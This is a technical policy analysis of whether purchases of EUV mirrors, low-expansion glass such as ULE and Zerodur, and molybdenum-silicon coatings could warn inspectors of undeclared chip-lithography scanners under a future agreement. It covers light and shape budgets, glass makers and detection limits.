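# Tracking purchases of EUV mirrors and low-expansion glass to detect undeclared lithography scanners

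## What EUV mirrors must do, and what makes a purchase a useful warning

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest layers of the most advanced computer chips. A machine called a scanner shines light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) onto a mask that carries the circuit pattern, and projects a shrunken image of the mask onto a silicon wafer. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, and ASML gets its optics from a single partner, the German firm Zeiss.

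Because so few companies are involved, states that agreed to cap advanced chip capacity could begin by registering every scanner ASML has sold. The obvious way for a state to evade the register would be to build its own scanners, but it would need mirrors of a quality that very few organisations have ever produced. If it could not make them, it would have to buy them, or the glass, coatings and instruments needed to make them, from a supplier who might notice. How much such a purchase would reveal depends partly on the physics of the mirrors and partly on who else buys the same things.

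### From the plasma to the wafer

The smallest feature a scanner can print is roughly k₁ × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics focus onto the wafer, and k₁ is a factor that depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, the older kind, use 193 nm light and have reached an NA of 1.35, so they can print lines of about 40 nm in one exposure. Standard EUV scanners have an NA of only 0.33 but can print 13 nm lines because their wavelength is fourteen times shorter.

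EUV light has such a short wavelength that air and glass both absorb it, so the whole optical path has to run through a vacuum and every optical element has to be a mirror. Ordinary polished surfaces reflect almost none of the EUV light that hits them head-on. ZEISS's *The light behind the digital age* describes a reflective coating of up to 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. Each boundary between layers reflects a little light, and the layers are spaced so that these weak reflections add up to at most about 70 per cent of the incoming light.

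To make EUV light, a nozzle fires about 60,000 tin droplets a second into a vacuum chamber, where a laser hits each droplet twice. A weak pulse flattens the droplet, and a strong one turns it into a plasma at around 220,000°C that radiates EUV. A large curved mirror, the collector, catches part of this radiation and focuses it at a point called the intermediate focus, where it enters the main part of the scanner. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* explains that some gas must flow through the source, even though it absorbs EUV, to carry off stray tin that would otherwise coat the collector.

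After the intermediate focus, the light enters the illuminator, a group of mirrors that spreads it evenly and sends it onto the mask from chosen directions. Two of these mirrors are arrays of small facets. The mask is also a multilayer mirror, with an absorbing pattern on top. The light strikes it at about 6 degrees from the perpendicular so that the reflected beam clears the incoming one. The projection optics then project the pattern onto the wafer at a quarter of its size, in a field of 26 by 33 millimetres.

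Shintake (2024), in *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?*, counts four mirrors in the illuminator of a current machine and six in the projection optics. With the mask, that makes eleven reflections between the intermediate focus and the wafer. The collector adds a twelfth, but engineers usually state the source's power at a point after the collector, so that figure already includes the collector's losses. ASML's newest generation, called High-NA because its numerical aperture is 0.55, has three illuminator mirrors and therefore one fewer reflection.

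### The light budget

If each surface reflects a fraction R of the light, R¹¹ of the light survives eleven reflections, so small differences in R compound quickly.

| Reflectivity of each surface | Share of light reaching the wafer | Source power that gives the same light as 600 W with 70% mirrors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 2.0% | 600 W |
| 65% | 0.9% | about 1,360 W |
| 60% | 0.4% | about 3,270 W |

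Near the top of the range, losing a single percentage point of reflectivity on every surface costs about 15 per cent of the light. (Shintake gets 1.3 per cent for today's machines because he multiplies 65 per cent only ten times, leaving out the mask.)

These shares are upper limits. ASML (2023) reported that its NXE:3600D scanner processes 185 wafers an hour at a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre. A 300-millimetre wafer needs about 21 joules at that dose, so 185 wafers an hour need an average of little more than one watt. Two per cent of a 400-watt source would be eight watts. The difference comes from pauses while the wafer moves and from losses not included in the simple product, such as absorption in the remaining gas.

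A builder with mediocre coatings could try to compensate with a stronger source, but there is little room to do so. ASML's current production sources give about 600 W, and van Gerven (2026), in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, reported in February that the company had only just validated 1,000 W. Mirrors that reflect 60 per cent would need more than 3,000 W to keep up with good ones. More power also heats the mirrors more. A mirror that reflects 70 per cent of 600 W has to get rid of the other 180 W without changing shape.

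Slower output is easier to accept. TechSpot puts ASML's recent models at about 220 wafers an hour. With mirrors that reflect 60 per cent of the light, the same machine would still manage around 40, since exposures would take about five and a half times as long. A weak source would reduce output much more. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, describes a prototype from a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, that is three to five years from mass production. If the 15 W is measured at the intermediate focus, an otherwise identical scanner using this source would process five or six wafers an hour with good mirrors and about one with 60 per cent mirrors.

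One wafer an hour is tolerable for a laboratory that wants a few chips, but it is a serious handicap for a state trying to escape a cap on capacity. A programme with weak light sources needs more scanners to reach the same output, so it has to order more mirrors. Matching one ASML machine would take about forty 15-watt scanners, even if their mirrors were good. Each scanner would need a collector, four illuminator mirrors and six projection mirrors, so the forty would need about 440 mirrors.

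A scanner with fewer mirrors could in theory avoid this problem. Shintake proposes one with two illuminator mirrors and two projection mirrors, which would pass about thirteen times as much light as today's design and expose 100 wafers an hour from a 20-watt source. By the same calculation, the Shanghai source would support about 75. The scanner would print more coarsely, with 24 nm lines at an NA of 0.2, and a hole through the middle of each mirror would block part of the image-forming light. The design is a computer simulation, and nobody has shown that it works in a factory. Fewer mirrors also do not guarantee fewer reflections. *High-NA In-Line Projector for EUV Lithography* (2025) describes a layout in which light strikes the same mirrors repeatedly, twelve times in all. Only 1.4 per cent of the light gets through, and one mirror would have to be about 1.3 metres across, which the paper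 calls technically infeasible.

### The shape budget

The shape of the mirrors matters more than their reflectivity to anyone trying to build a scanner alone, because a longer exposure can make up for lost light but cannot correct light that lands in the wrong place.

Even perfect optics blur an image slightly, because light spreads as it passes through an aperture. A system is diffraction-limited when this spreading, rather than faults in the mirrors, limits the image's sharpness. The usual threshold is Maréchal's criterion, under which the wavefront error, the total distortion of the light forming the image, should stay below one fourteenth of a wavelength. For EUV light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, that is 0.96 nm. The error is measured as a root-mean-square (rms), a kind of average over the whole beam. At the threshold, a point of light keeps about 80 per cent of the peak brightness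 that perfect optics would give it.

Soufli, Bajt and colleagues (2008), in *Optics and Multilayer Coatings for EUVL Systems*, divide the allowed wavefront error of 0.96 nm among six projection mirrors. They assume that the mirrors' errors are independent. Independent errors partly cancel, so the total is the square root of the sum of their squares, and six equal errors come to √6 times one of them. Each mirror may therefore contribute 0.96 / √6 = 0.39 nm to the wavefront. Reflection doubles the effect of any surface fault, because light that falls into a dip crosses it once going in and once coming out. Halving 0.39 nm gives an allowance of about 0.2 nm for the figure error, the departure of the mirror's overall shape from its design.

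That is roughly the width of a silicon atom, and for production it is too loose. A factory needs its image to stay sharp when the wafer sits a little too high or too low, and Soufli and colleagues cite work suggesting a limit of one fiftieth of a wavelength for the whole system, which leaves each mirror less than 0.06 nm. Set the target at a round 0.25 nm of wavefront error and the same arithmetic gives 0.05 nm. Zeiss has been there for years: Migura (2019), in *Optics for EUV Lithography*, lists figure errors below 0.05 nm on the mirrors of the scanners then shipping. (An rms error can be smaller than an atom because it averages heights over patches that contain enormous numbers of atoms.)

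Polishers also get only part of the allowance, because the coating, the mounting and the uncertainty of the measuring instrument use some of it. Roughness at finer scales has separate limits, because it scatters light either within the image, which lowers contrast, or out of the image.

The quadrature rule is only an approximation. With only six mirrors, it can understate the total error, because several may sag into the same egg-like shape and their errors then add directly. It can also overstate the total, because engineers can remove some errors by shifting the mirrors during alignment. One mirror of an American prototype scanner had a figure error of 0.35 nm against a target of 0.25 nm, and the builders left it alone because alignment would cancel most of the excess.

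Neither effect can make up for mirrors that are clearly out of range. If a programme polished six mirrors to 0.5 nm each, which would be excellent in most branches of optics, the wavefront error would be about 2.4 nm, between a fifth and a sixth of a wavelength. The peak brightness of a point would fall to roughly a quarter of the ideal. Much of the lost light would land in the gaps between the lines, so a stronger source would brighten the gaps as well as the lines.

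A simpler machine with only two projection mirrors could tolerate larger surface errors, about 0.34 nm per mirror at the diffraction limit. Migura gives 0.35 nm for the earliest of Zeiss's EUV systems, a small research tool. Tools of that type have two mirrors and printed fine patterns, but only in a field of 0.6 by 0.2 millimetres, which is far too small for a processor.

### When a scanner programme would be clandestine

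No agreement capping chip capacity is in force, although drafts with chip verification exist, such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A clandestine programme here means an effort to build scanners that a state hides from the parties to an agreement that requires it to declare them. China's national effort has an EUV prototype, which had made no chips by the time of James (2026), *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The effort may be secretive, and some of its purchases may break other countries' export laws, but it is not clandestine in this sense because China has not promised anyone that it will declare the machine. Everything that follows about detection therefore depends on a future agreement.

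Some work on verification suggests that advanced chipmaking would be very hard to hide even without tracking mirrors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that covert factories cannot produce frontier AI chips today, because they would be too large and complex to build unseen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that whistleblower programmes might be enough to expose a covert supply chain. Nobody has tested these judgements against a determined state. Tracking mirrors could also give an earlier warning than looking for factories. The optics for one High-NA machine take a year to produce, according to Nikkei Asia, and a newcomer would have to start buying glass and measuring equipment long before it had anything to install in a factory.

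### Four tests for a procurement tripwire

A procurement tripwire is an input whose purchase would warn outsiders that a clandestine programme exists. A good one passes four tests:

1. The programme needs the input.
2. The programme cannot make the input at home.
3. The programme must buy it from one of a few sellers.
4. Few innocent buyers want the same thing.

Any EUV scanner needs mirrors, but their number and coating depend on the design. In *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography*, Es'kin, Ivanov and Martynova (2026) consider 11.2 nm light, for which the mirrors would be coated with ruthenium and beryllium. An inspector who watched only for molybdenum-silicon coating equipment might miss a programme that used this wavelength, although the programme would also need a different light source.

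Whether a state can make an input at home depends on how good the input has to be, which differs between the two budgets. A state whose home-made coatings reflect only 60 per cent can still build a scanner without buying any, though the scanner will be slow. But if its home-polished mirrors have errors of 0.5 nm, the scanner cannot print the fine lines it was built for. Once domestic workshops reach the required quality, the state stops buying and tracking purchases no longer gives a warning, possibly without anyone outside knowing.

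Because few companies sell EUV mirrors and low-expansion glass, there are few order books to watch, and salespeople know most of their customers. A secondary market in used machines and salvaged parts makes this monitoring less effective, since a buyer can buy without going through the maker.

A purchase is a more useful warning when few innocent buyers place similar orders. Suppose a hidden programme places two orders in a year. If other buyers place ten similar orders, inspectors can investigate all twelve, but if they place a thousand, inspectors cannot pick out the two unless something else distinguishes them. Purchases of vacuum pumps would not be a useful warning, even though scanners need them, because so many other buyers order them.

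Export-control officials have long used similar criteria. The Wassenaar Arrangement (2018), a group of states that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses), selects items that are key to developing military capabilities domestically. It also considers whether the items are available from outside the group, whether states can control their export effectively, and whether the items can be specified clearly and objectively. Its list of more sensitive items should exclude general commercial materials and components, which is close to the test about innocent buyers.

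An export control succeeds when it prevents a sale, while a tripwire works when somebody sees the attempt, even if the sale goes through. But a tripwire also needs a clear specification, because a narrower description matches fewer innocent buyers. Hardly any customers would match a record that reads "aspheric mirror, figure error below 0.1 nm", compared with thousands for one that reads "glass".

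## Low-expansion glass for mirror bodies

An EUV mirror is a very thin reflective coating on a thick, stiff body. The body has to hold the coating's shape to within about 0.05 nm while the machine runs. Ordinary glass cannot do this because it expands when heated, and EUV mirrors always heat up in use.

### Heat and shape

EUV mirrors lose much more light than lenses do. Reimann (2023) compares a DUV lens system with 44 glass surfaces, which passes about 64 per cent of the light, with six EUV mirrors, which pass about 12 per cent. Each mirror absorbs nearly a third of the light that reaches it, and the absorbed light heats the mirror body. Glass conducts heat poorly, and in a vacuum there is no air to carry it away.

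The heat load falls steeply along the light path. With a 600-watt source and mirrors that reflect 70 per cent, the first illuminator mirror absorbs 180 W, the first projection mirror about 30 W and the last about 5 W. (The real figures for the projection mirrors are lower, because the pattern on the mask blocks some of the light.)

The coefficient of thermal expansion (CTE) is the fraction by which a material grows for each degree of warming. For low-expansion glass, engineers state it in parts per billion per kelvin (ppb/K). The growth of a body equals its CTE times its thickness times the rise in temperature, so a body 100 mm thick with a CTE of 5 ppb/K grows by 0.5 nm when it warms by 1 K. Fused silica, which is pure silica glass, has a CTE of about 500 ppb/K, so the same body would grow by 50 nm.

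Uniform expansion does little harm, because the face of the mirror moves forward by half a nanometre and the scanner can move it back. But the light falls on some parts of a mirror more than others. If the centre warms by 1 K more than the rim, the face bulges by about 0.5 nm even in low-expansion glass. A smooth bulge of that height has an rms error of about 0.15 nm, three times the allowance for a production mirror. In fused silica the rms error would be about 14 nm. Engineers can remove part of a smooth bulge by shifting the mirrors, but they can remove much less of a patchy one.

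The glass can also expand unevenly. If its CTE varies by 5 ppb/K from place to place, even a uniform temperature rise will distort the face by up to half a nanometre per degree.

### Two ways to make glass that hardly expands

The first method is to add titania (titanium dioxide) to silica. The American company Corning invented its version, ULE (for "ultra-low expansion"), in the 1960s for astronomy. About 7 per cent titania by weight cancels silica's expansion near room temperature.

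*Process for producing silica glass containing TiO2* (2009), a patent on optical material for EUV lithography, describes how to make the glass from silicon tetrachloride and titanium tetrachloride. The maker vaporises and mixes the two, which react with water vapour in a flame to form tiny glass particles. The maker can collect these as a porous body and heat it until it becomes clear, or let them land on a surface so hot that they fuse at once, as Corning does. The block then has to cool slowly in a last step called annealing, whose temperature also affects the glass's expansion.

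The titania content has to be extremely uniform. If 7 per cent titania offsets 500 ppb/K, each percentage point offsets roughly 70, and a drift of 0.07 points shifts the CTE by 5 ppb/K. Small fluctuations during deposition leave thin layers, called striae, with slightly different amounts of titania. Because the mirrors are curved, polishing cuts across these layers, which wear at slightly different rates and leave ripples. Corning's patent *Method to avoid striae in EUV lithography mirrors* describes one way to prevent this, which is to heat a plate of glass until it sags into a curve, so that the layers follow the shape of the mirror, and then polish the top.

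The second method produces a glass-ceramic, which is part glass and part crystal. The best-known one is Zerodur, sold by the German company Schott. Schott melts a glass containing lithium, aluminium and silicon oxides, casts it and cools it slowly, then reheats the block so that very small crystals form and grow inside. These crystals shrink as they warm, while the glass around them expands, and with the right proportion of crystal the two effects nearly cancel. Reheating a large piece can take several months, according to Schott's technical note *TIE-37* (2006).

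SCHOTT can make blanks (unpolished mirror bodies) up to 4.25 m across this way. SCHOTT's *Technical Details* lists grades by their average CTE between 0 and 50°C. The loosest grade, Class 2, allows ±100 ppb/K, Class 0 allows ±20 ppb/K, and the tightest, Class 0 Extreme, allows ±7 ppb/K. Customers can also order a version optimised for a temperature they choose.

### Where expansion crosses zero

An average close to zero is not enough for an EUV mirror, because the CTE changes with temperature. In titania-doped silica it rises from slightly negative to slightly positive and is exactly zero at one temperature, the zero crossing. Near that point,

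CTE ≈ a × (T − T₀),

where T is the temperature of the glass, T₀ is the zero crossing and a is the slope. Corning's data sheet for code 7973, a type of ULE tailored to EUV, implies a slope of 1.7 ppb/K per degree. The physicists behind *$3\times10^{-16}$ Stable Laser Deployed on a 4.3 km Mountain* (2026), who built part of a laser from this glass, think that 1.2 is more typical.

A 100 mm body whose expansion coefficient has a slope of 1.7 ppb/K² grows by less than 0.09 nm when it warms by 1 K from its zero crossing. If it starts 5 K above the crossing, the same warming makes it grow by 0.94 nm. A maker therefore has to set the zero crossing close to the mirror's operating temperature, which differs between mirrors because their heat loads differ. *TiO2-containing silica glass and optical member for lithography using the same* (Iwahashi, Kikugawa and Koike, 2011), a patent held by the Japanese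 company Asahi Glass (now AGC), describes a glass whose expansion is near zero while intense EUV light is striking it.

The target zero-crossing temperature is easy to miss. The laser physicists ordered 7973 glass with a zero crossing at 40°C, give or take 5°C. Other parts of their assembly also affect its expansion, and they designed the whole assembly to cross zero at 30°C, but it crossed at 20°C. They attributed part of the discrepancy to their assumed slope of 2.4, which came from a glass of unknown origin, and the rest to the 5°C tolerance.

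The temperature at which the CTE crosses zero also has to be nearly the same throughout the block. In *Development of an ultrasonic system for super-precise measurement of zero-CTE temperature* (2010), Kushibiki, Arakawa and colleagues reported an EUV-grade ingot in which it varied by only 1.6°C. With the slopes above, that is a variation in CTE of 2 to 3 ppb/K. They measured it with ultrasound, so the maker doesn't have to cut up the block for samples.

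For comparison, Corning allows thermal expansion to vary by 10 ppb/K across the premium grade of its ordinary ULE, code 7972, and by 15 ppb/K across the mirror grade. SCHOTT's *Technical Details of ZERODUR®* guarantees a variation of less than 10 ppb/K for pieces of up to 0.3 tonnes and less than 30 ppb/K for pieces of up to 18 tonnes. The best pieces are far more uniform than guaranteed. Hartmann, Jedamzik and colleagues, in *Glass ceramic ZERODUR®*, report variations below 5 ppb/K in telescope blanks 4 m across, so a telescope blank can be about as uniform as the glass for an EUV mirror.

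### Which glass goes where

Both materials have been used for EUV mirrors. The first generation of EUV tools had optics and masks made of Zerodur. *ULEGlass with Improved Thermal Properties for EUVL Masks and Projection Optics Substrates*, a paper from Corning, calls ULE the material of choice for both uses. Corning has an interest in that conclusion, but NIST, the US standards agency, also lists ULE as a key component of EUV machines and photomasks. One clear advantage of ULE is that it has no crystals. In a glass-ceramic such as Zerodur, the crystals and the glass around them can wear at different rates, which makes the smoothest finishes harder to reach.

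Zerodur's use is more certain elsewhere in the scanner. The wafer stage's position must be measured to within nanometres, so the parts that serve as the measuring reference must not expand. *Glass ceramic ZERODUR enabling nanometer precision* (2014), by Jedamzik, Kunisch and colleagues at Schott, describes the material as well established in critical parts of lithography machines. DUV scanners also need such parts.

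Cordierite, a ceramic of magnesium, aluminium and silicon oxides, is also a candidate for the mirrors that help a stage measure its position. In *近零膨胀堇青石陶瓷的制备* (a paper on making near-zero-expansion cordierite), 王, 贺 and colleagues (2024) added a little lanthanum to the ceramic and got its CTE to within 20 ppb/K of zero at 22°C. They say this meets the requirements for a stage mirror. The same CTE would be poor for a mirror body in the projection optics of a fast scanner.

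Inspectors who find low-expansion material in a lithography workshop cannot assume that anyone there is making EUV mirrors. They could also miss mirrors made of Zerodur if they watch only for ULE.

The best grades keep changing. *Corning's Extreme ULE glass debuts for next-gen High-NA EUV chipmaking*, in Tom's Hardware, describes a newer Corning glass for masks and mirrors that will face stronger light sources. Corning is expanding its plant in Canton, New York, partly to make more of it. The expansion will cost $315 million, of which the US government is paying up to $32 million, according to *Schumer announces 32 million CHIPS award for Corning Inc's Canton plant*, from Senator Schumer's office.

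### The makers

Corning and Schott are the two established suppliers. AGC's patent shows it has developed titania-doped glass for EUV, though a patent is not evidence of sales. Another Japanese company, Ohara, makes a glass-ceramic called Clearceram-Z. Ohara's *CLEARCERAM®-Z Supports NASA SBIR* (2026) describes the material's use in a NASA-funded project on lightweight mirrors for space, aerospace and defence. Russia has its own glass-ceramic, Astrositall, which resembles Zerodur.

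China makes both kinds of material. Feilihua (菲利华), a Hubei company that makes quartz glass for chip factories and aerospace, produces titania-doped silica. Its researchers and staff at Chengdu Guangming, a large Chinese maker of optical glass, wrote *超低膨胀玻璃的发展及应用* (刘, 耿 and colleagues, 2024), a review of low-expansion glass.

The most specific Chinese figure comes from another Feilihua paper, *超低膨胀合成石英玻璃关键制造工艺研究* (a study of the manufacturing process), in which 张, 刘 and colleagues (2024) report a CTE within 20 ppb/K of zero between 0 and 35°C. They call this the leading level in China but acknowledge that foreign makers are still ahead.

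| Material | CTE | Temperature range | Variation within a piece |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ULE (Corning 7972) | 0 ± 30 ppb/K | around room temperature | 10 or 15 ppb/K, by grade |
| Zerodur Class 0 | 0 ± 20 ppb/K | 0–50°C | under 10 ppb/K up to 0.3 tonnes |
| Zerodur Class 0 Extreme | 0 ± 7 ppb/K | 0–50°C | under 10 ppb/K up to 0.3 tonnes |
| Feilihua titania-doped silica (2024) | 0 ± 20 ppb/K | 0–35°C | no figure |
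| EUV mask blanks, strictest class of the SEMI P37 standard | 0 ± 5 ppb/K | 19–25°C | – |
| EUV-grade ingot measured by Kushibiki and colleagues | zero at about 23°C | – | about 2–3 ppb/K |

The temperature ranges differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, Feilihua's 2024 glass seems close to ordinary ULE and well below EUV grade. If its figure is an average over the range, as Schott's are, an error of 20 ppb/K would put the zero crossing 12 to 17 degrees away from the target.

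Feilihua has probably improved since. Its half-year report, 菲利华's *2026年半年度报告* (2026), announces breakthroughs in the weight and size of its titania-doped ingots and describes their expansion and uniformity as close to the advanced international level. These are the company's own claims to investors, and the report gives no measurements for this glass. It also reports ingots of more than two tonnes, but these are high-purity synthetic silica, which it lists separately from the low-expansion glass.

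Uniformity across a large block is the harder problem. In *超低膨胀石英玻璃热膨胀系数检测原理、方法及系统集成技术综述*, a review of ways to measure the glass's expansion, 魏, 唐 and colleagues (2025) describe uniformity as a focus of current research in making the material. They favour ultrasound for large blocks, as Kushibiki and colleagues did fifteen years earlier, but say researchers still need to measure the speed of sound more precisely. Chinese glass-ceramics seem to be behind as well. In *超低膨胀微晶玻璃发展现状及应用*, a review from a Chinese crystal-research institute, 赵, 蒋 and colleagues (2023) note a gap with the best foreign products. A company could still have made a recent advance and chosen not to publish it.

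Chinese optics companies have also bought from the foreign glassmakers. The China Project's *China’s semiconductor industry can’t quit German optics* found that Ohara was a major supplier in 2020 and 2021 to MLOptic, which makes optics for the Chinese lithography company SMEE. Optowide, another optics firm, bought optical glass components from Schott in 2019. The company filings do not show that any of this was low-expansion material. Both suppliers sell many kinds of ordinary glass, so it would be hard to tell from the buyer, seller and value of a sale alone whether the glass was low-expansion.

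### How much glass innocent buyers use

A rough estimate is enough to compare scanners with telescopes. Suppose each of the ten illuminator and projection mirrors in a standard EUV scanner has a body 60 cm across and 10 cm thick, which is probably too large for several of them. A body of that size weighs about 62 kg in ULE and 72 kg in Zerodur, so a scanner would need 600 to 700 kg of glass. For the larger High-NA machines, ZEISS lists about twelve tonnes for the projection optics and more than six for the illuminator. These weights are a firm upper limit on the glass because they include tens of thousands of other parts.

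A single telescope can use far more glass. The main mirror of the European Southern Observatory's Extremely Large Telescope, under construction in Chile, has 798 Zerodur segments, or more than 900 with spares. Each finished segment is a hexagon about 1.4 m from corner to corner and 5 cm thick, so it weighs roughly 160 kg. The whole set weighs about 150 tonnes, enough glass for more than 200 scanners. Even the programme with forty weak scanners would need only 25 to 30 tonnes, less than a fifth of the telescope's total.

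The segments are too thin to make bodies 10 cm thick, but some telescope blanks are thick enough. A blank 4.25 m across and 10 cm thick could yield about 37 discs of 60 cm, enough for three scanners. Thermal expansion can vary by less than 5 ppb/K in blanks of this size, so a state with a real or invented telescope project could obtain useful mirror bodies without ordering anything that looked like part of a scanner. It would still have to find out whether the glass could be polished to EUV standards.

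Other buyers are more numerous but use smaller pieces. Satellites carry low-expansion mirrors. Airliners navigate with ring laser gyroscopes, which sense rotation by sending laser beams both ways round a closed path. SCHOTT's *Applications of ZERODUR®* lists laser cavities and tiny prisms for these gyroscopes, and also lists lithography for phone and television displays. Physics laboratories buy ULE for the cavities that keep lasers at a steady frequency. *A basic introduction to ultrastable optical cavities for laser stabilization* (2023) calls ULE the most common choice for these cavities, usually with a zero crossing at 30 to 35°C because it is easier to hold a cavity's temperature steady by heating than by cooling.

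Most of these buyers can use ordinary grades. The main innocent demand for EUV-grade glass comes from lithography itself, especially from makers of EUV mask blanks. A mask blank is 152 mm square and 6.35 mm thick and weighs about a third of a kilogram, so 1,900 of them contain as much glass as the mirrors of one scanner. The blanks are too thin to be made into mirror bodies, but a country that makes its own might want to buy the glass in large blocks, which could also be made into mirrors.

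### What an order for glass would reveal

Purchases of ordinary low-expansion glass are a poor indicator of undeclared scanners. China and Russia both produce such materials, and foreign suppliers sell them to telescope builders, gyroscope makers and many others. An order from a Chinese optics company could easily be for the stage of a DUV scanner, which the company has no reason to hide.

EUV-grade glass is a better indicator. A production scanner with a 600-watt source needs it, very few companies make it, and it has few buyers outside mask making and the scanner industry. The laser physicists are among those few, but a laboratory needs only a few small pieces. An order for dozens of thick, wide blanks whose thermal expansion varies by only 2 or 3 ppb/K would be hard to explain as laboratory work. If the buyer also asked for several different zero-crossing temperatures, the order would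 suggest a set of mirrors that will run at different temperatures.

A programme with a weak source might not place that order, because its mirrors would heat up less and could use glass that expands more. Suppose a 600-watt source warms a mirror by 1 K. Under the same conditions, a 15-watt source would warm it by only 0.025 K. A 100 mm body with a CTE of 20 ppb/K, the limit Feilihua reported in 2024, would then grow by 0.05 nm. By that measure, Chinese glass is already good enough for a slow scanner, as long as the room temperature stays very steady and the striae do not spoil the polish. The state would need forty slow scanners to match one ASML machine, and they would use more glass in total, but it could make that glass domestically.

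Low-expansion glass can also be stored for years. A state that expected an agreement could therefore buy EUV-grade blanks before it took effect, and inspectors who began monitoring orders afterwards would miss those purchases.

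## Molybdenum-silicon coatings

The reflective coating on an EUV mirror is about 0.3 micrometres thick and consists of 40 to 50 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, each pair about 7 nm thick. Both materials are cheap and common, so tracking their purchase could not reveal a scanner programme. The ability to deposit them evenly enough is much rarer, and whether a state has to buy that ability abroad depends on how accurate the layers must be.

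### Weak reflections in step

Light reflects where the refractive index changes, and at 13.5 nm the indices of molybdenum and silicon differ by only about 0.075. With the optical constants that Es'kin and colleagues use, a single boundary between the two reflects about 0.14 per cent of the light. Brightness is proportional to the square of a wave's height, so if ten boundaries reflect waves whose crests line up, the combined wave is ten times as high and a hundred times as bright as the wave from one boundary, which is roughly 14 per cent of the incoming light.

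The crests line up when the extra path down to the next pair and back equals one wavelength. This is the Bragg condition:

2d cos θ ≈ λ,

where d is the period (the thickness of one pair), θ is the angle between the light and the perpendicular, and λ is the wavelength. For light that arrives head-on, the formula gives a period of 6.75 nm. Real coatings have a period of 6.9 to 7.0 nm, because the wavelength is about 3 per cent longer inside the layers than in a vacuum.

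Adding more pairs raises reflectivity only up to a point, because both materials absorb EUV light. Light that travelled down to the fiftieth pair and back would lose about 90 per cent of its intensity. Es'kin and colleagues calculate a reflectivity of about 72 per cent for 60 perfect layers. The Fraunhofer Institute for Applied Optics and Precision Engineering (IOF) in Jena, Germany, puts the theoretical limit at 75.4 per cent. With niobium or ruthenium in place of molybdenum, it gives limits of 74.6 and 72.1 per cent respectively.

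### Why real coatings fall short

Molybdenum-silicon mirrors lose reflectivity mainly because the two materials react where they meet, forming a thin layer of molybdenum silicide that blurs the boundary. Yakshin, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2010), in *Properties of broadband depth-graded multilayer mirrors for EUV optical systems*, calculate that 1 nm of silicide at every boundary lowers a mirror's reflectivity by about 4 percentage points.

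Roughness and oxidation account for most of the remaining loss of reflectance. Rough boundaries between layers scatter light, and the top layer of silicon reacts with air to form an oxide that absorbs it. Bajt, Alameda and colleagues (2001) report in *Improved Reflectance and Stability of Mo/Si Multilayers* that each additional 0.1 nm of fine-scale roughness on the mirror body lowers reflectance by about 2 percentage points.

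Bajt and colleagues, most of them at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, reduced the mixing by putting boron carbide barriers between the molybdenum and silicon. The silicide is at least twice as thick where molybdenum lands on silicon as where silicon lands on molybdenum. They used 0.4 nm of boron carbide at the first boundary and 0.25 nm at the second. Mixing shrinks the coating, and the barriers cut this shrinkage from 0.52 to 0.36 nm per pair of layers, so they reduced the reaction but did not stop it. With 50 pairs, the coating reflected 70.0 per cent at 13.5 nm, compared with 68.8 per cent for Livermore's best earlier coatings without barriers.

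The method for making these coatings has been public for over two decades. The patent *Multilayer films with sharp, stable interfaces* describes barriers of boron carbide and related materials for EUV mirrors.

### Forty years of records

Layered mirrors are older than EUV lithography. In 1981, Underwood and Barbee showed that a layered mirror could form an image with soft X-rays that struck it almost head-on. Twenty years later, Livermore had reached 70 per cent reflectivity at the wavelength the chip industry wanted, and reflectivity has improved very slowly since then.

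A research group at the Dutch physics foundation FOM, which worked with Zeiss from 2005 to 2010, reported molybdenum-silicon mirrors that reflected up to 69.5 per cent. *Nanometer interface and materials control for multilayer EUV-optical applications* (2011), a review of the field by the group's leading members, usually cited as Louis and colleagues, gives special attention to barrier layers. A second Fraunhofer institute, IWS in Dresden, then set a record of 70.75 per cent in a project led by Zeiss. The institute's *World record for the reflectance value of EUV lithography mirrors* attributes the result partly to a new coating machine delivered in April 2014. Fraunhofer IOF (2016) reported 69.9 per cent.

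Higher reflectivity requires a third material. *High-reflection Mo/Be/Si multilayers for EUV lithography* (2017) reports that coatings with added layers of beryllium, whose dust is toxic, reflect more than 71 per cent of light at 13.5 nm.

Laboratories set reflectivity records on favourable samples, often small, flat and extremely smooth, so a supplier's routine results are a better guide to what a scanner needs. *EUV Technologies and Capabilities*, from Rigaku, a Japanese instrument company that also sells coatings, lists a best result of 69.2 per cent and routine results of 66.5 to 67.5 per cent. Large mirrors can come close to the records, however. Fraunhofer's *EUV optics* gives almost 70 per cent for mirrors up to 660 mm across.

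The record reflectivity has risen by less than one percentage point since 2001, so a newcomer has a nearly fixed target and can read how others reached it.

### Eleven mirrors that must match

By the Bragg condition, the wavelength a mirror reflects best is proportional to its period. If the period is 1 per cent too large, the peak moves by 1 per cent of 13.5 nm, or 0.135 nm.

One mirror could tolerate a small error in the period of its coating, because it reflects well over a band of about 0.5 nm. But light in a scanner is reflected eleven times, and each reflection narrows the band. If the reflectivity curve is roughly bell-shaped, eleven identical mirrors narrow the band by a factor of √11, to about 0.15 nm. Real curves have flatter tops, so the true band is somewhat wider. If the periods of the eleven mirrors scattered by 1 per cent, the scanner would lose most of its light, since some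 mirrors would reflect poorly at wavelengths that others reflected well. It would lose roughly a sixth of its light at a scatter of 0.3 per cent, and about 2 per cent of its light at a scatter of 0.1 per cent.

The period also has to vary across each mirror. Light strikes the middle and the edge of a curved mirror at different angles, and the period must be thicker where the angle is larger to satisfy the Bragg condition. Es'kin and colleagues calculate that the period of one of their mirrors ranges from 6.93 nm for light that arrives head-on to 10.51 nm at 47.8 degrees.

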